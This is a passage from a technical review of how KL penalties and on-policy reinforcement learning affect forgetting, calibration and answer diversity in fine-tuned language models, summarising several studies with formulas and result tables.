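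The two remedies acted on different text. InstructGPT's penalty compared the models on prompts like those customers sent, so a larger β mainly held the policy to its old answers on those prompts. The pretraining gradients were computed on the kind of text from which the model had learned to read and translate.

### Forgetting and distance on the new task

Later work on checked rewards found much smaller losses, even without a KL penalty (β = 0). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. It compared GRPO, with β = 0 and a reward of 0 or 1, with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised answers came from the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

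They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (academic knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (programming). Because a higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, benchmark scores stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

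Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the runs that forget differ from those that don't in their forward KL, KL(base || tuned), measured on the new task's prompts. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71% of the variation in the language models' forgetting.

The relationship was tighter in a small experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network on images of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it only on the digits. During fine-tuning, any digit with the same parity as the one in the image was a correct answer, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a 6. Many output distributions therefore solve the task equally well. Forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing, and supervised and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. Reverse KL explained 93%, total variation distance 80%, and measures of how far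 the weights had moved between 34% and 58%.

This correlation could have a hidden cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the labels directly. For each image, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the digits of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. In the digit experiment, then, forgetting depended more on the network's final distribution than on the training algorithm.

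The oracle test is strong evidence for the small network, but the evidence for language models is still a correlation across runs. Even if KL on the new task predicts forgetting well, penalising it may not be a good way to reduce forgetting. The two may be correlated because the same weight updates cause both, and a penalty could reduce the KL without reducing forgetting by the same amount.

### The smallest change that solves a task

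Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability q, its pass rate. For a correct response, the base probability is q times the probability given that the answer is correct. Any policy that always answers correctly therefore has

KL(π || π_ref) = log(1/q) + KL( π || π_ref given a correct answer ).

The second term is zero only when the policy is the base model conditioned on success. Of all policies that always solve the task, this one has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the base model, log(1/q), which is 1.39 nats at a pass rate of 25%.

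If the 25% consists of one correct answer with probability 0.20 and another with 0.05, the possible solutions differ considerably:

| Policy that always answers correctly | Reverse KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|
| Keeps the 4 to 1 ratio | 1.39 |
| Always gives the common answer | 1.61 |
| Always gives the rare answer | 3.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match its labels, so it can produce the result in the last row if the person or model writing the labels prefers the rare answer. Reinforcement learning starts from the answers the policy already samples, and the policy samples the common answer four times as often as the rare one.

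The minimum divergence applies to each prompt separately. Two prompts with pass rates of 45% and 5% average 25%, but their minimum divergences are 0.80 and 3.00 nats, which average 1.90. A task can require a larger divergence than its overall accuracy suggests.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, even at β = 0, reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward can converge to the successful policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting point. They describe training as alternating between two steps. The first removes the wrong responses from the current policy's distribution and rescales the rest, and the second fits the policy to the result. Convergence is proved for the case where every fit is exact or nearly exact and the possible policies form an exponential family that includes a perfect policy. The optimum for a very small β is the same policy, so in this ideal case adding a weak penalty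 does not change the result.

Real training takes small gradient steps instead of exact fits, and a neural network's policies don't form such a family. Even without a network, the result can differ. Suppose each of the three answers above (two correct, one wrong) has its own adjustable score, or logit, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward with no penalty. The more common correct answer gets larger updates because the policy produces it more often. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the ratio between the two correct answers has grown from 4 to 1 to about 51 to 1.

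The reverse KL at that point is 1.47 nats, close to the minimum of 1.32 for a policy that is right 99% of the time. On-policy training has kept the policy near the base model, but the policy has almost stopped giving one of the base model's correct answers. A KL penalty would pull the ratio back towards 4 to 1, but only weakly if β is small.

### On-policy data or negative examples

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it can push wrong answers down. To separate this from on-policy sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry questions:

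| Objective | Trains on the policy's current samples | Pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 | Yes | No |
| SimPO, a preference method | No | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No |

The simple form of REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. REINFORCE and GRPO, the two on-policy methods, reached a given accuracy with far less KL divergence and kept more of the old skills, so negative examples don't seem to be the main cause of the difference.

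Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on one of three tasks (IFEval, MMLU or Countdown) and measured the average drop on the other two, on mathematics problems and on two safety tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, each cell below gives the gain on the task it trained on, then the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points:

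| Training task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE learned little on Countdown, so its low forgetting there isn't very informative. On IFEval, it learned about as much as GRPO but forgot more than twice as much. GRPO's way of computing advantages may therefore reduce forgetting a little, although both methods forgot far less than supervised fine-tuning.

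Samples from the starting model may not be fresh enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the starting model had written. In principle, these labels follow the base model conditioned on success, which is the smallest move away from it that achieves success. They are equivalent to the oracle labels in the digit experiment. Yet the models forgot a great deal. Llama-3.2-1B, trained this way on MMLU, dropped 34.6 points on the other tests and ended 39.3 nats from the starting model.

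The likely reason is that a model trained for two epochs on at most five stored answers per prompt can memorize those answers, which changes it much more than matching their distribution requires. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of every epoch, supervised fine-tuning reached a similar or higher accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. A good label distribution is evidently not enough if the model overfits a small sample from it. Generating new answers once per epoch also takes less compute than generating them at every step.

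A simulation in which bell curves represent old and new skills shows how on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, could protect old skills. In it, supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target || policy) and reinforcement learning minimises KL(policy || target). If the policy is a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old skill compared with 0.64 for supervised fine-tuning. If the policy has one curve for the old skill and another that is free to move, reinforcement learning shifts the second and leaves the first almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning loses 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement learning also begins to forget when the new target is far enough away. The simulation assumes that the policy can change one part without disturbing the other.

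Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 with GRPO. They argue that GRPO forgets less because its reward has no effect on prompts whose responses all score the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning always pushes the model towards the label.

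Lai and colleagues' own filtering experiment fits this account poorly. They removed prompts on which the model had never succeeded, about half the data, and forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If such prompts cause few updates, removing them should have made little difference. The KL penalty may still have applied to these prompts, so that removing them also removed part of the penalty, but they didn't test this.

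The filtering result, the four-way comparison and the benefit of fresh samples all suggest that on-policy data matters more than selective updates. The two factors aren't fully separate, though, because a trainer has to sample a policy's responses to find out whether they all succeed or all fail.

### Exceptions to the KL relationship

Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL predicted forgetting in their own runs. GRPO produced the smallest KL and the least forgetting, but across all models, methods and tasks the correlation between the two was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain 27% of the variation in forgetting. On MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama forgot more when trained on its own stored answers than on another model's, even though training on its own answers gave a lower KL (39.3 nats compared with 48.4).

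Combining tasks weakens the correlation further. Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown produced a KL of roughly 850 to 1,250 nats and fine-tuning on MMLU produced 9 to 48 nats, yet the drops were similar in size. A developer therefore can't use the KL at which one task caused damage to set a safe limit for another. The GRPO runs in this comparison also had a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so their small KL doesn't show how close on-policy sampling alone keeps a model to the reference model.

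A study of model internals raises a further doubt. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then continued training from that checkpoint using reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The resulting model kept more of its earlier skills than the fine-tuned one, even though its KL from the base model was larger. This can happen because KL counts every change in the output, including rewording that leaves an answer correct.

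They suggest that forgetting depends more on whether training preserves the model's circuits, the internal components that carry out a task. They found 297 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that the base model needed to answer chemistry questions. After reinforcement learning, the circuit included about 68% of these heads, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

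Each circuit contains about half of the model's 576 heads, so a random set of the same size would include 51% of the base circuit in the first case and 46% in the second. The overlap after reinforcement learning is clearly above chance, while the overlap after supervised fine-tuning is only slightly above it. The circuits are also for chemistry, the new subject, rather than for the skills the model forgot.

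The study doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because it measured KL on the retention benchmarks, while *RL's Razor* measured it on the new task. The study covers one model, and its reinforcement learning began from an already fine-tuned checkpoint. It does show that a lower output KL, even on the old tasks, doesn't necessarily mean less forgetting.

The base model's pass rate is also an imperfect guide to forgetting. If harder tasks require larger changes from the base model, a low pass rate should go with more forgetting. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on single tasks for 600 steps and tested them on ten other benchmarks. On a navigation task, the 2-billion-parameter model started at 3.5% accuracy and lost 40.5% of its score on its worst-affected benchmark, while the 4-billion-parameter model started at 27.6% and lost 1.2%. But the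 8-billion-parameter model lost 15.0%, even though it started at 28.7%, slightly above the 4-billion-parameter model. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the correlation between initial skill and retention was 0.395, too weak to rely on with so few cases.

Training can badly damage a model's other skills even when the new task requires little change to the model. The smallest model already answered 49.4% of a set of medical questions correctly before training. After one GRPO run on those questions with no KL penalty, its score on a test of counting objects in pictures fell from 82.5% to 26.9%.

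Averages can hide such losses. The 2-billion-parameter model's average across the ten benchmarks was 0.4% higher after navigation training, because gains in visual mathematics and general reasoning offset the 40.5% loss in counting. The drops reported by Chen and colleagues are also averages, so a value near zero doesn't rule out a large loss on one skill.

### What the explicit penalty adds

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, measuring forgetting after training GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The trade-off between gains on the target task and drops on other tasks was similar except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. Over two epochs, these text models retained their skills mainly because of on-policy sampling, and the penalty was largely redundant.

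Lai and colleagues removed the KL penalty (β = 0.01) from training on their sequence of seven visual tasks. Final accuracy barely changed, falling from 60.0% to 59.5%. But training became unstable in the later tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints before it converged. The scores without the penalty therefore come only from runs that converged, so they make training without it look better than it was.

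The difference is larger on their general tests. MMMU has college-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object appears in a picture. The team ran each test with and without asking the model to reason first.

| Test | Before training | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, with reasoning | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU, direct answer | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
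| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answer | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE, with reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct answer | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

The penalised model did better on four of the six tests and averaged 2.9 points higher across all six. Most of that gap comes from POPE with reasoning, where the unpenalised model often reported objects that weren't there. Without that test, the average gap is 0.6 points. On the same POPE questions without reasoning, the unpenalised model scored higher. The penalty seems to have protected the model's reasoning about pictures more than its ability to recognise what is in them.

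Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly stabilises training and isn't the primary reason for low forgetting. That is fair for the seven tasks, but a 14-point difference on POPE is too large to dismiss. Combining on-policy sampling with the penalty didn't guarantee retention either. ReMax, another on-policy method, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning at the same β = 0.01.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that the datasets used by Lai and colleagues are two to seven years older than the model, so pretraining may already have covered similar material. They assembled five visual reasoning tasks released in 2025 and found that reinforcement learning on them in sequence caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. They attribute this to the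 gap described earlier, which is that GRPO measures KL only on the current task's prompts, while the forgetting occurs on other prompts.

Kumar and colleagues used three of these tasks. Each cell below gives GRPO's relative change on the worst-affected of the ten benchmarks, first without a KL penalty and then with one.

| Training task | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −40.5% / −33.2% | −1.2% / −6.3% | −15.0% / −14.2% |
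| Medical questions | −31.4% / −36.0% | −25.0% / −16.8% | −8.1% / −7.6% |
| Visual puzzles | −24.8% / −28.4% | −25.8% / −7.8% | −28.5% / −9.6% |

The worst loss was smaller with the penalty in six of the nine cases, but by more than eight points in only three. The penalty could also reduce the loss in one skill while increasing it in another. After navigation training, the smallest model's loss in counting shrank from 40.5% to 16.4%, while its loss on questions about documents grew from 13.4% to 33.2%. Averaged over three random seeds, this model's worst loss was 41.1% without the penalty and 33.2% with it, so the modest benefit isn't just due to chance.

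These pairs don't isolate the effect of β, because the unpenalised runs in the table used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Most cells also come from a single run. The pairs are still enough to show that a KL penalty on the training prompts doesn't reliably prevent a large loss elsewhere.

Applying the penalty to other inputs worked better. In one test, Kumar and colleagues fed the model 1,280 sequences of random tokens and penalised the KL between its predictions and the original model's. After navigation training, the 2-billion-parameter model's worst loss was 14.5%, less than half the loss with the usual penalty, and its accuracy on the task was higher (84.2% compared with 75.7%). This run used GSPO, a method related to GRPO, and GSPO alone had a worst loss of 27.9%. Their full method, CFA, replaces KL with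 a distance between average token embeddings and kept the worst loss below 10% in all nine cases.

For text models in runs of a few hundred steps, the explicit penalty therefore adds little to what on-policy sampling already preserves. For models that also process images, it sometimes prevents a serious loss, but not reliably. InstructGPT's results with a hundredfold larger β suggest that when the penalty fails, strengthening it on the same prompts is a poor remedy. The penalty could matter more in a long run, where small drifts that the reward neither favours nor corrects have longer to accumulate. The runs compared here were too short to test that. Shenfeld and colleagues trained for one epoch, Chen and colleagues for two, and Kumar and colleagues for 600 steps.

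## Calibration and diversity of answers

A benchmark score can rise while a model's confidence becomes a less reliable guide to which of its answers are right, or while the model loses all but one of its ways to solve each problem. A KL penalty holds the policy's probabilities near those of the reference model, but even the exact optimum of the penalised objective can be badly calibrated and give most right answers very little probability.

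### Probability and stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to an answer, or the number it writes in its response, such as "I am 70% sure". These can differ widely, because the model samples the written number like any other text.

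Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of calibration. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model's confidence is always 100% and its accuracy is 63%, its ECE is 0.37.

In 2023, OpenAI plotted GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers against how often those answers were right. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, but the post-trained model was much less so. The plots compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or a KL penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a separate 2023 finding that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their probabilities. A developer who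 checks only one of these measures can therefore misjudge the other.

### What the optimum does to calibrated probabilities

Suppose a reference model is perfectly calibrated on questions with two options. When it gives one option a probability of 0.6, that option is right 60% of the time. Training then gives a reward of 1 for right answers, and the reverse-KL optimum multiplies the odds of each right answer by exp(1/β), which is 7.39 at β = 0.5. A right answer that started at 0.6 rises to 0.917. On questions with more options, a right answer that started at 0.2 rises to 0.649.

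With these new probabilities, the policy is unexpectedly underconfident. On the training prompts, the answers it gives with probability 0.917 are always right. As β approaches zero, that probability approaches 1 and the mismatch disappears.

Overconfidence can appear on prompts whose answers the policy has not learned. Suppose it can't tell the questions where the 0.6 option is right from those where it is wrong, so it must treat them all alike. The 0.6 option then earns an average reward of 0.6 and the other earns 0.4. The optimum multiplies the odds by exp(0.2/β):

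| β | Probability of the favoured option | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 60% |
| 0.04 | 0.996 | 60% |

The reward causes this because a policy that always picks the more likely option is right 60% of the time, while one that samples the two options in proportion to their probabilities is right 52% of the time. The penalty slows the shift, but no finite β prevents it unless the options are equally likely. How far the shift carries over to new prompts in real models is an empirical question.

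### Measuring and rewarding stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary paragraphs removed so that the model would often lack evidence. One run used the ordinary reward of 0 or 1 for correctness. Another used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model also writes a confidence q between 0 and 1 and receives

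reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average with an honest confidence of 0.6, but only 0.2 with a claimed confidence of 1. Because p² rises with p, the model also has a reason to give the answer most likely to be right.

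Some scoring rules lack this second property. If the reward used the logarithm of the confidence instead of the square, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, which is more than the honest answer earns.

The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages over six tasks the models hadn't trained on. The classifier is a second language model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

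| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, its training task, and raised it on other tasks. In each case the ECE almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers, which is consistent with a model that claims nearly 100% confidence on every question. The error fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards the claimed confidence, while accuracy barely changed on the other tasks. The RLVR model's stated confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

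Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLVR reduced the ECE from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics but raised it from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere, while RLCR reached 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

Damani and colleagues also tested the average probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens as a measure of confidence. It was inflated, with an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, because the model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning. Yet it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other measure they tested on that task, so the model's probabilities contained useful information that its written confidence left out. For a reasoning model, the share of independent attempts that reach an answer is a better estimate of that answer's overall probability, though it takes more compute.

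Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model kept an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On unfamiliar tasks, its ECE was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. One variant, which began with supervised training on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks after mathematics training, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

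All these runs had β = 0, so they don't measure what a penalty would have changed. The theory gives little reason to expect that one would have helped much. As with the expressions of doubt discussed earlier, the penalised optimum keeps the confidence levels that the reference model used in its right answers. Here the reference model was badly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 93% if all its calibration error was overconfidence. A penalty strong enough to preserve those confidence levels would also have preserved an ECE of 0.40 to 0.53. RLCR rewards calibration directly, so it can correct poor calibration already present in the reference model.

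### Counting successes over many attempts

The most common measure of lost diversity is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. Testers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% for every k. A model that solves each problem on 30% of attempts scores 30% at k = 1 but 99.7% at k = 16.

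Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it is only an indirect measure of diversity. A model with one reliable solution to every problem would have a perfect score and no diversity. Pass@k is still informative about diversity because models often fail on hard problems when all their attempts follow the same wrong idea.

### A target with little diversity

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often asks for narrow output. They compare two responses at the reverse-KL optimum, where the normalising constant cancels:

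log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward response becomes about 10⁴³ times more probable than the other. A learned reward rarely gives two responses the same score, so a small β puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response. When two correct answers do have equal rewards, their probability ratio stays the same as under the reference model, so lowering β does not make the rarer one more likely relative to the common one.

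When the rarer of two responses has the higher reward, β determines which is more probable at the optimum. In one simulation, the common response has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model and a reward of 0.75, while the rare one has a log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1. They are equally probable at the optimum only when β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132.

| β | Common response : rare response |
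|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 : 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 : 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 : 11 billion |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. The papers disagree because they define "collapse" differently. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if all its high-reward responses have high probability, so a distribution that gives one of them a probability of one in 11 billion is not diverse. Their definition is more useful for a developer who samples 16 or 256 attempts.

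Their argument is less complete for rewards of 0 or 1, because at the optimum the right answers may be unevenly distributed but are no less diverse than before training. Their experiment showed a larger loss of diversity. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either digit in the right format. With an ordinary penalty and coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up printing a single digit, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Either the base model's preference was already extreme, or training overshot the optimum.

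*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective, which creates a pressure that a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. In an earlier example, this pressure raised the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers from 4:1 to about 51:1. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. An answer with probability 0.05 then gets four times the weight of one with probability 0.20, which cancels the effect of being sampled a quarter as often. A KL penalty can still be added to keep the policy near the reference model, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

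*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers a network that can't represent the ideal target exactly. Suppose the reference model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, and the network has only two options. It can keep both answers in the ratio 4 to 1 and be wrong 1% of the time, with a reverse KL of 1.32 nats, or it can always give the more common answer, with a reverse KL of 1.61 nats. The narrow policy has the higher objective whenever β is below 0.034, because its 0.01 advantage in reward then outweighs the extra KL penalty. As β shrinks, smaller and smaller gains in accuracy are enough to outweigh any loss of diversity. This prediction is qualitative, and it probably doesn't explain the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' test, because a choice between two digits is simple enough that the network should be able to represent the target.

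### Raising the reward of rare right answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the trainer finds the responses whose reward is above a threshold and picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

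If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, then at β = 0.1 the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22. This exactly offsets its lower reference probability, so at the optimum each answer has a probability of almost 0.5, instead of about 0.9 and 0.1. In many MARA runs on the two-digit test, the model printed 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

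Subtracting the usual penalty from this reward cancels π_ref(y) and leaves a constant minus β · log π(y). Among correct answers, MARA is therefore an entropy bonus, which spreads probability evenly over different texts, whether or not they contain different ideas. This could be a problem for long responses. At β = 0.01, a correct response that is 100 nats less probable than the anchor earns a bonus of 1, as much as it earns for being correct, even if it differs only in being clumsily worded.

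The results on open-ended tasks are encouraging but less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with a learned reward, then measured the average number of functionally distinct answers per prompt. The average was 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 with MARA and a reverse-KL penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and a forward-KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA models also scored higher with a separate reward model. But a measure of diversity in meaning, which fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO, was no higher with either version of MARA. In a drug-design task, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules at the lower of two thresholds, but they were no more structurally varied.

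### Direction of KL or strength of the penalty

Several groups attribute the lost diversity to reverse KL, which they describe as mode-seeking because it only weakly penalises a policy that covers just part of its target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain GRPO's lost diversity this way in *Beyond Mode Collapse* and propose a method that approximates forward KL minimisation.

This explanation has limits. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the familiar contrast between the two KL directions comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple, such as one bell curve to a target with two peaks. A flexible distribution can match the whole target by minimising either direction. Runs with β = 0 also lose diversity, even though, as Lambert notes, reinforcement learning is exactly a reverse-KL minimisation only when the penalty is included. Switching the penalty to forward KL does not make rare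 answers more likely, because its optimum also keeps equally rewarded responses in their reference proportions.

*The Choice of Divergence* presents some of the most direct evidence for changing the divergence. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries using the BIRD dataset, then tested it on BIRD and on Spider, which uses different databases. Before training, the model answered each prompt eight times. Training applies no penalty on prompts the model often got wrong. On prompts the model got right at least six times, training drops the reward and instead penalizes divergence from the starting model, computed on stored correct answers. This penalty uses either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure that compares both models with their average.

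| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| JS on mastered prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

The new methods kept more of the starting model's pass@16 on Spider, but they differed from the reverse-KL run in more than the direction of the KL. The reverse-KL run applied its penalty to every prompt, using the policy's own samples, while the new methods rehearsed stored correct answers on mastered prompts only. The reverse-KL run also followed GRPO's standard implementation. If that means it used the k3 estimator in the loss, its gradient at each token was that of a forward KL, as Shah and colleagues and others have shown, so the run didn't actually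 optimise a reverse KL.

The results depended on the penalty's coefficient and on which prompts it was applied to. With a JS coefficient of 0.01, pass@16 was 68.1 on BIRD and 80.8 on Spider, about the same as GRPO with no penalty. Raising the coefficient to 0.2 gave the scores in the table. When the team applied the JS term to all the training prompts, pass@16 rose to 76.6 on BIRD and 90.3 on Spider, but accuracy with one attempt fell to 57.4 on BIRD, below GRPO with no penalty. Near the reference model, JS divergence is a quarter as large as KL, so the same coefficient gives a weaker penalty with JS.

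Some evidence also favours the forward direction. With the coefficient fixed at 0.01, the team tried intermediate divergences on the mastered prompts, and pass@16 on Spider rose steadily from 80.1 to 83.6 as they moved closer to forward KL. Strengthening the reverse-KL penalty was not an easy substitute, because with a coefficient above 0.02 the model learned no better than with DAPO.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison of the effects of the KL penalty's strength and direction. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the model can't succeed by guessing a final answer. They evaluated 256 attempts at each of 200 unseen problems.

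Their target is the base model conditioned on success, with its wrong answers filtered out. They call their method α-DPG, and its setting α moves from forward KL to this target at 0 towards reverse KL at 1. With forward KL, each correct response gets the weight

target probability / policy probability − 1,

and each wrong one gets −1. If the target gives two proofs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the policy gives them 0.95 and 0.04, the weights are −0.16 and 4. The update makes the overused proof less likely even though it is correct.

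| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| Forward KL to the target (α = 0) | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |

GRPO without a penalty solved 11 fewer problems than the untrained model, given 256 attempts. On one problem the team examined, all 16 of its proofs were identical. A penalty with β = 0.1 removed this loss, but also most of the gain in pass@1. Forward KL to the filtered target solved only two more problems than the penalised run, with pass@1 about one point higher. When training favours coverage over pass@1 in this way, the size of β explains nearly all of the preserved coverage.

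The choice of divergence may matter more when a developer also wants high accuracy on the first attempt. At α = 0.96, the model nearly matched unpenalised GRPO on pass@1 and solved ten more problems within 256 attempts. This setting is close to reverse KL, so the result gives little support to forward KL, but it suggests that an explicit target can preserve coverage with less loss of accuracy. Kruszewski and colleagues ran plain GRPO only at β = 0 and β = 0.1, so an intermediate value might have reached the same balance. They also tested only one base model and one kind of task.

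## Safety training

A KL penalty can preserve refusals and other trained behaviour only if the reference model already has them. When reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which has only been pretrained, that model is usually the reference, so even a perfect penalty would preserve its willingness to answer harmful requests. If the reference is a chat model with safety training, the penalty can preserve its refusals, but trainers usually compute the penalty on mathematics or code, where refusals rarely come up.

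### Verifiable rewards and supervised fine-tuning

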